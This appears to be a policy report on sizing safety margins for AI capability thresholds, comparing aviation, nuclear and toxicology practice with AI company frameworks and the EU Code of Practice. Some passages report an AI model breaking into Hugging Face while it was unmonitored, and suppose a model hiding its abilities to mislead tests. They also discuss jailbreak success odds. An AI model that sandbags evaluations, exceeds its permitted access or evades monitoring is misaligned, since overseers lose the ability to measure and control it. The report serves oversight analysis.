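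The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also limits how much an airliner may fly according to the evidence on fatigue. Under the FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), a manufacturer may receive approval for a new airliner before it has finished testing a full-size airframe for fatigue. Until the test is complete, no aircraft of that model may fly more than half the number of cycles the test airframe has completed. If the test has reached 20,000 cycles, the limit is 10,000, and it rises as the test continues. The finished design then has a "limit of validity", and aircraft that reach it are grounded until the manufacturer produces new evidence, even if the review is late. If an AI developer promises only "periodic" reviews, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 framework, its thresholds have no such expiry date.

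In nuclear plants, a sensor that triggers a safety system may gradually drift from the true reading between checks. US rules require operators to set the trigger so that the automatic system corrects the problem before the plant exceeds its safety limit. The setting must therefore allow for errors in the sensor and for the time the system takes to work.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) gives an example. A manufacturer specifies that a sensor may drift by 0.25% of its range every six months, but operators calibrate it only every 24 months. If the drift always goes in the same direction, the four periods add up to 1%. If the drift is random and independent from one period to the next, some tends to cancel out, and engineers can take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives 0.5%.

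The industry standard that the NRC endorses favours the larger figure for sizing the margin and the smaller one for checking whether the sensor has behaved as expected, because a generous tolerance in that check could hide a faulty instrument. Operators learned from experience that these allowances matter. The NRC reports that poor settings may have let some plants run outside their permitted values, and reports of drifting settings were once so numerous that it considered drift as a safety issue for the whole industry.

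### Fixed factors in toxicology

Toxicologists usually set safety margins without considering time. They find the highest dose that has no effect on animals and divide it by 100 to get a dose they consider safe for people. A factor of ten allows for humans being more sensitive than the animals, and another factor of ten allows for some people being more sensitive than others. If the highest dose that has no effect on rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

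The factor of 100 goes back to Lehman and Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration in the 1950s. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* describes their choice as arbitrary. European food regulators use the factor as a default, and their *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* recommends replacing part of it when there are specific data on a substance. *G × E interactions as a basis for toxicological uncertainty* points out that the factor, if applied inflexibly, can be too large for one chemical and too small for another.

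A fixed factor can work for a chemical because the chemical's toxicity doesn't increase every year. The Berkeley limit of a 25-point rise is similar. It leaves the same margin whether the developer's next review is in a month or in two years, although much more can change in two years.

### A sizing rule for AI thresholds

The engineering examples suggest a simple rule for quantities that grow by multiplication, such as the expected number of attacks. It is an illustration and not an established standard:

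Action level = limit ÷ (measurement error × growth over the review interval and response time)

The measurement error is expressed as a factor, so an error of 2 means the true value may be twice the measured one. The response time is how long the developer needs to put mitigations in place. If the quantity doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) over T months.

Suppose a developer reviews its models every six months and needs three months to install safeguards. In the worst case, a review finds the danger just below the action level, so the developer does nothing. At the next review, six months later, the danger is well above that level, and it keeps growing for three more months while the developer installs the safeguards. The margin must therefore cover nine months of growth.

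If the danger doubles every four months, it doubles 2.25 times in nine months, growing about 4.8-fold. If the limit is 100, the developer must act at 21. If the danger doubles every seven months, it grows about 2.4-fold over the same period, and the developer can wait until 41. Allowing for a twofold measurement error doubles the required margins to about 9.5-fold and 4.9-fold, and lowers the action levels to about 10 and 21.

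The table shows how the required margin depends on the review interval, with three months to respond in every case.

| Months between reviews | Danger doubles every 7 months | Danger doubles every 4 months | Every 4 months, with a twofold measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8× | 2.8× | 5.7× |
| 6 | 2.4× | 4.8× | 9.5× |
| 12 | 4.4× | 13.5× | 26.9× |

A shorter response time helps as much as a shorter interval. If the developer prepares its safeguards in advance and can switch them on immediately, a six-month interval requires a margin of 2.8 times instead of 4.8. The developer would need the same 2.8 times margin if it reviewed its models every three months and still took three months to respond.

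The required margin is sensitive to the doubling time. A developer that expects the danger to double every seven months will choose a margin of 2.4 times. If the danger actually doubles every four months, that margin can run out in about five months, before the next review begins.

Aircraft engineers do the calculation in the other direction, starting from the smallest crack they can detect and working out when to inspect. Suppose a developer's tests can first detect a danger reliably at one-eighth of the limit. The danger then has to double three times to reach the limit, which takes 12 months if it doubles every four months. Reviewing every six months, half that time, would leave six months to respond.

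The rule must take a different form for test scores, because they cannot keep doubling on a scale that stops at 100. In the earlier example, the Berkeley rules required action at 55 and experts scored 90, which left a margin of 35 points. If 10 of those points cover measurement error, 25 are left for nine months of growth. The margin is wide enough if novices' scores with the best available model rise by less than about 2.8 points a month. A developer could estimate this rate by running the same uplift study with successive models.

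### How fast the danger grows

The doubling times of four and seven months come from measurements of the length of task that AI models can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) measures the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days for models since 2024. METR lowered the results of recent models by up to 20% in a March correction.

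The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). This figure is for METR's stricter measure, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. Four months is therefore a reasonable assumption for recent progress, but not the most cautious one. At one doubling every 89 days, nine months of growth would require a margin of about 8.4 times.

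Task length is only a proxy for danger. It is probably most useful for cyberattacks, where a model that can work longer without help can complete more of the attack alone. It is a weaker guide to biological weapons, since models didn't help novices complete the core laboratory exercises in Hong and colleagues' trial. A developer that assumed biological risk doubled whenever task length did might act much too early.

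It might also act too late, because task length doesn't reflect how many people can use a model. Suppose the risk from each user doubles every seven months as models improve, and the number of potential attackers doubles every twelve months as prices fall. Over nine months, the risk from each user grows by a factor of 2.4 and the number of potential attackers by a factor of 1.7, so the total risk grows by a factor of about 4.1. A margin based on capability alone would cover only the factor of 2.4.

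Developers also need separate growth rates for new models and for those already on the market. METR's trend describes how much better the newest models are than earlier ones. A model already on the market doesn't improve at that rate, but people can find better ways to use it.

### Room for later enhancements

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much post-training enhancements can add to a model's capabilities, including tools such as web browsers, better prompts, programs that turn a model into an agent, and methods for choosing the best of many answers.

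To compare these techniques, the researchers calculated a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation a developer would need to get the same improvement without the technique. They took a model's score before and after applying the technique, estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that reached the higher score without it, and divided that by the computation used to train the original model.

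Toolformer was a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator and a search engine. It scored higher than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computation to train, so the tools improved performance by more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. Teaching the model to use the tools took only about 0.1% of its original training computation.

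Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, 0.01% of which is $5,000. Improving a frontier model could therefore be affordable for many people who could never train one.

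Some techniques cost much more to run. In one experiment, a model generated 100 answers to each mathematics problem and a second model chose the best. The gain was more than 26, but each answer cost about 200 times as much. That would deter many users at first, but more people can afford such techniques as prices fall.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the results of dangerous-capability tests as a lower bound on what a model might later do. They recommend a safety margin, which they call a "safety buffer", so that the model stays below the dangerous level even after people improve it.

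The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It covers models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, and developers have since built several of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into their products. If testers already use an enhancement, the score includes its benefit, so the margin only has to cover enhancements that people have yet to discover or that testers haven't used.

The estimates were also rough when Davidson and colleagues made them. They ran no experiments and relied on published results from researchers who had reasons to choose tests that made their techniques look good. They estimated a gain of 1.2 million for two techniques combined on a mathematics benchmark, and they considered some of their figures implausibly high. A large gain can also mean that extra training computation barely helps with that test. Many enhancements improve only one kind of task, and combining several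 probably gives less than the product of their separate gains. The estimates also don't measure how much an enhancement would add to a novice's chance of making a weapon.

The survey still gives a reason to doubt small buffers. If Anthropic's Yellow Line was a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is the low end of one reader's guess, a single enhancement with a gain of 5 in the relevant skill would use up most of it, and one with a gain of 20 would far exceed it.

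A developer may need a smaller buffer if it runs the model on its own servers. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the developer could monitor what users send and receive, and restrict features or access when it notices a dangerous enhancement. The developer of an open-weight model has no later review at which it can respond. Suppose the risk from a released model doubles every 12 months because of new techniques and cheaper hardware. A closed model then needs a margin of about 1.7 times to cover nine months of growth, while an open-weight model that people will use for three years needs a margin of 8 times.

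### Buffers and reviews in company frameworks

Developers have often built a buffer into the pass mark of a test. In 2023, according to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and considered the threshold met if the model passed at least half the tasks. A model that succeeded 10% of the time on five of ten tasks and never on the others would meet this threshold, although it would fail 95% of its attempts overall.

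This is a cautious pass mark, but Anthropic could not have told how long the buffer would last without also knowing how fast success rates were rising. If they rose from 10% to 80% in three months, the buffer would run out much sooner than if the same rise took two years.

Google's mechanism is more flexible because it can adjust its alert thresholds (its early-warning triggers) or test more often when progress speeds up. Suppose Google tested its models every six months, needed three months to respond and expected the danger to double every seven months. If the doubling time fell to four months, then under the sizing rule Google would have to either lower an alert threshold from 41% of the limit to 21% or keep it at 41% and test about every two months.

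Since Google isn't obliged to make these changes, a stronger commitment would specify the rate of progress at which the company must lower its alert thresholds. Anyone who knew the rate could then check whether Google had kept its promise.

Most companies also lack a precise limit from which to calculate a margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. But all twelve companies it assesses score below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. Their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" rather than numbers, so a developer can't set a margin by dividing the threshold by 4.8.

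A well-sized margin can still fail if the developer postpones its review. With a doubling time of four months, a three-month delay raises the required margin from 4.8 times to 8 times. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with four other industries in which governments set or enforce safety rules. French nuclear operators, for example, must submit periodic safety reviews and have the regulator extend their licences. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies mostly governed themselves, with no mandatory and continuous outside oversight. A company busy with a release can therefore delay a review just when it needs one.

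### Growth that comes in jumps

The sizing rule assumes steady growth, but AI capabilities may improve suddenly. A new technique can become public overnight, and a developer can replace a model with a much better one between two scheduled reviews. If the danger grows tenfold in a week, a 4.8-fold margin will be too small, even if average growth over several years matches the trend.

Aircraft engineers recognise a similar limit to inspection. As an airframe ages, many small cracks can form close together and weaken the structure before inspectors can reliably find them. Under the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1530C*, inspections are no longer enough to keep an aircraft safe once this widespread damage begins. The FAA requires manufacturers to modify or replace the affected parts before then.

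AI developers can reduce the problem by reviewing a threshold after certain events as well as on fixed dates. These events might include training a new model, giving an existing one new tools or learning of a technique that greatly improves its results. This works for changes the developer makes itself, but less well for enhancements that others discover, because attackers may start using them before the developer hears of them.

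Nuclear operators can also tell when their assumptions are wrong. If a calibration shows that a sensor has drifted further than expected, they must immediately check whether it is working properly. An AI developer could similarly check its growth forecast against what happened. If it expected a danger to grow by a factor of 2.8 in six months but found that it had grown by a factor of 4, it would have good reason to shorten the time until the next review, even if the result was still below the action level.

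A developer could base its margin on unusually fast growth rather than average growth. Under the standard that the NRC endorses, an allowance should cover 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. An engineer can meet this standard with a simple statistical method, using the largest of 59 independent measurements as the allowance. If each measurement were the growth of AI capabilities over nine months, collecting 59 of them would take 44 years.

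When data are too scarce, the standard tells engineers to choose a cautious upper bound and record their reasons. AI developers are in this position. They could, for example, use the fastest growth they have seen over any nine-month period and add an allowance for even faster growth. The allowance would be a judgement, but outsiders could examine the reasons for it.

### Tests that cannot measure the remaining distance

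A margin is useful only if the developer can tell how much of it is left. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". In June, METR also said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes intolerably dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours. With a margin of 4.8 times, the developer should act at 21 hours. But a result of "at least 16 hours" could mean 17 hours, which is below the action level, or 90 hours, which is almost at the limit. Adding a twofold allowance for measurement error lowers the action level to between 10 and 11 hours, which METR's tasks can still measure. The wider margin is more practical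 here because the developer can tell when a model has reached the action level.

Developers can also write harder tests, but a test built from tasks that take people weeks is slow and expensive to prepare. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, evaluators would have to make the longest tasks in their tests eight times longer each year to keep up, for example going from 16 hours to 128.

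Until they have such a test, developers could follow the aircraft inspectors and assume the worst that the result allows. An inspector who finds nothing assumes the part contains the largest crack the method could have missed. A developer whose model reaches the top of a test would assume the model has crossed the threshold, unless other evidence shows it has not. OpenAI came close to this approach in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

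A model can reach the top of an easy test without being dangerous. Assuming that a model with a top score is dangerous is reasonable if the test's hardest tasks are close to the dangerous activity, but it would be excessive for a biology exam that many harmless models can pass.

### The cost of too much margin

Each allowance for uncertainty makes the developer act earlier. With a doubling time of four months, a margin of 9.5 times means acting 13 months before the danger reaches the limit. If the developer also adds a factor of two for unknown enhancements and another for unreliable safeguards, the total margin becomes 38 times and the developer acts 21 months early. If it has to withhold a model for that long, its customers lose the benefits of a product that may still be far from dangerous.

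The nuclear industry avoids some of this excess by separating expected changes from random errors. In the example, the 4.8-fold growth is expected, so the developer must allow for all of it. The remaining three factors of two may be independent uncertainties, which are unlikely to all be at their worst together. Treating each as one doubling and taking the square root of the sum of the squares gives about 1.7 doublings instead of 3. The total margin then falls from 38-fold to about 16-fold, and the developer acts 16 months early instead of 21.

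This reduction is justified only if the errors are unrelated. A model that hides its abilities could make both a capability test and a test of its safeguards misleading. The developer should then multiply the factors in full, as nuclear engineers add dependent errors directly.

A developer can also make the margin less burdensome by requiring less drastic action at first. In the example with a limit of 100 and a twofold measurement error, it could start preparing safeguards at about 10. Once it can switch them on immediately, it no longer needs to allow three months to respond and can wait until about 18 to restrict the model. On the same trend, customers would keep unrestricted access for about three more months, and the margin would still last until the next review.

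## How company frameworks and the EU Code use and revise margins

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to meet the AI Act's obligations. Its Safety & Security Chapter, which is for developers of the most advanced AI models, requires signatories to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and to give regulators the details. By 2025, some companies were already adding safeguards before they knew whether a model had crossed a threshold.

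### What the Code requires

Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's Code, a developer defines risk tiers for each major danger, such as cyberattacks. Each tier is a capability threshold, sometimes combined with other criteria such as a risk estimate. The developer must describe in advance which safeguards it would need at each tier. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do now.

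Requiring an unreached tier ensures that a developer always has a higher limit to compare its next model with. Astra has already reached both of OpenAI's cybersecurity levels, so if OpenAI used only these levels to comply with the Code, it would have to define a third. Without a third level, OpenAI could not say how close its next model was to requiring stronger protection.

The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people bypass or switch off. Developers must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. A regulator could cite that mistake as a reason for OpenAI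 to use a wider margin next time.

The Code requires a margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't specify its size. One developer could choose a margin of 1.5 times and another 10 times, and both could call their choice appropriate. If the danger doubles every four months, the smaller margin lasts about ten weeks and the larger one about 13 months.

Even requiring a margin of a set size would achieve little by itself, because the developer also chooses the limit. With a fivefold margin, a developer that sets its limit at 100 acts at 20, while one that sets it at 400 can wait until 80. Regulators therefore need to examine the limit and the margin together.

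There is a case for not specifying the size of the safety margin in the Code. Developers use different tests, and a figure that suits one danger may be wrong for another, as with the fixed safety factors in toxicology. A number could also become outdated between reviews. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, and a danger that doubles every four months grows 64-fold over two years. Without a set number, however, regulators must judge each margin individually, which requires staff who can challenge a developer's evidence.

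### Forecasts, expiry conditions and reviews

For each risk that has tiers, a developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made with other developers, but the developer must explain its assumptions.

Such a forecast can show whether the developer is preparing early enough. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within six months and a 60% chance within a year, and needs three months to build the safeguards. If it waits until a review in six months to start, the safeguards will be ready in month nine. If the probability rises steadily between the two dates, the model has a 40% chance of reaching the tier by then. Under the Code, once a developer can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable,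 it must take measures to keep the risk acceptable before going ahead.

The developer must also tell the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, which foreseeable conditions would make its safety justification no longer hold. For example, it could write that the justification holds only until the cost of running the model falls tenfold, or until someone releases a tool that lets novices use the model as well as specialists do. If a listed condition were met, the developer would have to update its report to the AI Office.

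This duty comes closest to the margin Raman and colleagues asked for, one that accounts for affordability, access and expertise. But the developer writes the list, and the Code doesn't explicitly require the list to include prices.

The Code sets several occasions for review.

| Occasion | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Every 12 months after a model goes on the market | Reassess its whole framework, taking account of expected changes over the next 12 months |
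| Signs that the framework has become inadequate, such as a serious incident | Reassess the framework without waiting for the annual date |
| Every six months, for its most capable models on the market | Send the AI Office an updated report on the model |
| A change that undermines the safety justification | Update the report within a reasonable time |
| A deliberate change to a model that requires an update | Reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the change |

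The six-month rule covers only a developer's most capable models, and the developer can skip the update if a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed. An older model could therefore become 90% cheaper without triggering a six-month update. The developer must still update the report if people's use of the model changes enough to undermine the safety justification, but this depends on the developer noticing the change and judging it large enough.

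A developer could close this gap with the lighter tests that the Code requires between full assessments. The developer chooses what triggers these tests, and the Code lists user access as one possible trigger. For instance, a developer might test again whenever the number of users grows tenfold, even if the model hasn't changed.

The Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, so the Commission could fine a developer only for breaking the Act. But a developer with a poorly justified margin would find it harder to show that it had complied.

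Enforcement also depends on expertise. In a statement published with the Code, its chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody there was responsible for following frontier developments and working out their implications for the Office. Without such staff, the Office would struggle to tell whether a developer's forecast was realistic.

### Acting before the answer is clear

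In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the capability threshold itself. Google thought a later version might reach it within months, so it sped up its work on mitigations. The early warning gave the company time to prepare without having to withhold the model.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological and similar weapons, and its trial had shown notable uplift. It therefore released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. This let Anthropic sell the model while it continued to investigate.

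OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, treating it as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In June, about a month before the launch, the company had announced that its models were approaching that level and described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. The best reported score on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, or about 16 points a month. At that rate, a 25-point margin would last about six weeks. The first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, so the company had about two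 months to prepare.

OpenAI had less warning with Astra. After a few days of evaluations, it concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. Because Critical models need safeguards even during development, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools.

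The early action gave OpenAI just under four weeks before it released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI used the time to test and strengthen protections against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. By launch, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these are different models, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the delay.

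Other safeguards are still important at a 91.5% refusal rate. An attacker who tried ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers to detect harmful requests, and at launch it limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI recognised the danger too late to protect the earlier stages of development, when Astra may already have had Critical capabilities. A trigger between High and Critical might have prompted the stricter controls sooner. OpenAI's first Critical model in cybersecurity came only about seven months after its first High one, so a company that reviewed this danger once a year could have missed the whole transition.

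The precautions also had drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits on Astra would also stop some businesses and agencies from using it to fix their own security flaws.

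Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, between its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the lower for known weapons and the upper for novel ones. The company had been using ASL-3 protections since Opus 4, so the placement probably added little immediate protection. It is mainly useful as a warning to prepare for a model that crosses the upper threshold.

Precautionary classifications make it harder to learn whether a margin was the right size. A developer that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger can't tell whether it acted too early unless it later determines whether the danger was real. OpenAI kept testing Astra and reached a conclusion, which makes that case more informative. Developers could do the same for other models and publish their conclusions, which would also give regulators the record of past accuracy that developers are asked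 to consider under the Code.

### When a revision loosens the rules

A company can respond to new evidence by making its rules less strict. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, relied on what the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls "if-then" commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

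In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this approach with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It introduces regular Risk Reports, outside reviews of some of them, and a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

Some commitments still apply whatever competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic must maintain at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. Anthropic makes a looser commitment for models that reach the threshold for automating AI research, which is to pursue the relevant goals on its roadmap.

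A roadmap goal can still lead to improvements. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic wrote the goal and judged whether it had been met, and it can revise its goals. Meeting a goal also doesn't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable.

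One reason for the change is that capability thresholds have become harder to assess. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* reports that Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty in measuring them, particularly in biology. This uncertainty is a good reason to publish fuller assessments, but a weaker one to relax a promise to stop. Fuller assessments let a developer explain evidence that a pass-or-fail result would hide, but a developer that can't measure a danger accurately also needs a wider margin.

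The stronger argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, the public might lose a cautious developer without becoming much safer. Critics reply that a company's promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would hurt the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi recounts a list of complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One was that the new policy abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the list with examples of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including a delay to its Mythos model.

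Anthropic issued four versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for automating AI research.

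Frequent revisions let a company correct mistakes quickly, but they can make it hard to tell whether a model became safer or the threshold moved. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most new versions of its framework, so readers can see how the wording changed. It could also apply the old and new thresholds to the same models and publish both results. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the company would have to explain why the higher risk was acceptable.

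Events in November 2026 showed that a looser policy doesn't always lead to less caution. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of its policy that month. The Future of Life Institute criticised the company for racing to build AI that can improve itself. At the end of the month, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its security and other safeguards. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

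A quantity that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks. The six-week delay is therefore useful for finishing safeguards that are nearly ready, but it couldn't make up for a margin that was far too small. The delay was also voluntary, so it doesn't guarantee that Anthropic would delay the next model.

OpenAI mostly tightened its practices after the Hugging Face breach. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

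OpenAI wanted to go beyond its 2023 framework, which it believed no longer covered enough of the danger. A model can cause harm during training, before anyone decides whether to release it. In November, OpenAI described a system in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

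These changes could make future decisions stricter or more flexible, because a safety case can reveal a danger that a capability threshold misses but can also justify releasing a model that a fixed rule would have stopped. Constantin argued in August that the 20% monitoring cost was the only number anyone could hold OpenAI to until it published more.

Critics also questioned who would carry out the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

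xAI may be the clearest case of a company loosening its framework. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but they did not apply to the model under the final framework.

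### How independent graders scored the frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, a risk management organisation, compared 12 company frameworks with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for no evidence of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%.

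The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding for AI risk management, a much younger field than aviation safety. But companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's best commitments. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

One of the two criteria especially relevant to safety margins is how often a company promises to test its models. Anthropic scored 100% because its policy set testing intervals based on both time and computation. Naver scored 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

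The other criterion is whether a company monitors changes outside the model, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper ways to bring out its capabilities. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored 50%, and Meta scored 25% for recognising that money may become less of a barrier to misuse. Most companies had therefore not committed to tracking changes that could use up a safety margin even if a model's capabilities stayed the same.

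SaferAI also found no company with a firm numerical limit on how often its misuse safeguards may fail, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without such a limit, a developer can't easily decide how much of its margin to reserve for safeguard failures.

The scores measure written commitments, so they can't show whether a company keeps its promises or sets its thresholds at sensible levels. A careful company could score worse than a careless one that wrote a more detailed document. The ranking also depends on what the assessor chooses to count. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

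Anthropic's score may no longer apply to its current policy, because the assessment covered version 2.2. Critics accuse the company of abandoning a promise from that version in version 3.0.

### Who should set the thresholds

Companies currently make most of the decisions. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. SaferAI found that almost no company committed to seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept.

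The Michael Dukakis Institute raised this objection after OpenAI classified Astra. It praised the company's unusually open disclosure but noted that Critical was "OpenAI’s threshold, on OpenAI’s scale, assessed by OpenAI". Outsiders could not tell whether another developer's model with a different label was equally dangerous. The institute proposes a registry that lists models that have crossed important thresholds, the supporting evidence and the required safeguards.

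Companies have advantages in setting thresholds because they know their models best and can respond much faster than a legislature. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion. A threshold written into law might have taken months to change, and lawmakers might have chosen a test that models soon passed.

Speed doesn't resolve the conflict of interest in letting companies judge their own models. Competition makes the conflict worse because a careful developer may lose customers to a careless one.

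Amodei now wants governments to make some of these decisions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of developers and governments. Mathur reports that Amodei calls for a law that would stop companies from training or deploying models that cross specified capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block their release or internal use.

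He also proposes that a much more capable new model should not help with research on its successors for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will begin with a voluntary 14-day wait. If AI is speeding up its own development, a wait like this could make a safety margin last longer by slowing the capability growth that the margin has to cover.

Calvin had been sceptical of Anthropic's earlier legislative work. In October he complained, among other things, that a draft bill the company had shared with Congress would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. A law could therefore set thresholds and still give regulators too little power to enforce them.

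A government should set the limit on how many deaths or how much economic damage to risk, because that is a question for the public. The size of the margin is a more technical question, so companies could propose one and independent evaluators could check it. Under the EU Code, developers currently choose both the limit and the margin, although they must justify their choices to the AI Office.

Governments also need to avoid rewarding vague promises. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives developers a reason to keep their commitments but also a reason to word them vaguely. A law could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring every developer to publish a measurable limit, the size of its margin and the date by which it must review both.

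## How limits fixed once differ from limits with a margin

A fixed limit stays the same until somebody changes it, with no allowance for developments in the meantime. Some fixed limits prohibit an outcome or practice, while others are numerical triggers that require a developer to act once it passes them. A prohibition can last for decades because it describes a harm, which doesn't become more acceptable as technology improves. A trigger can become outdated because it measures something that only tends to accompany the harm, and with new technology the two may no longer occur together.

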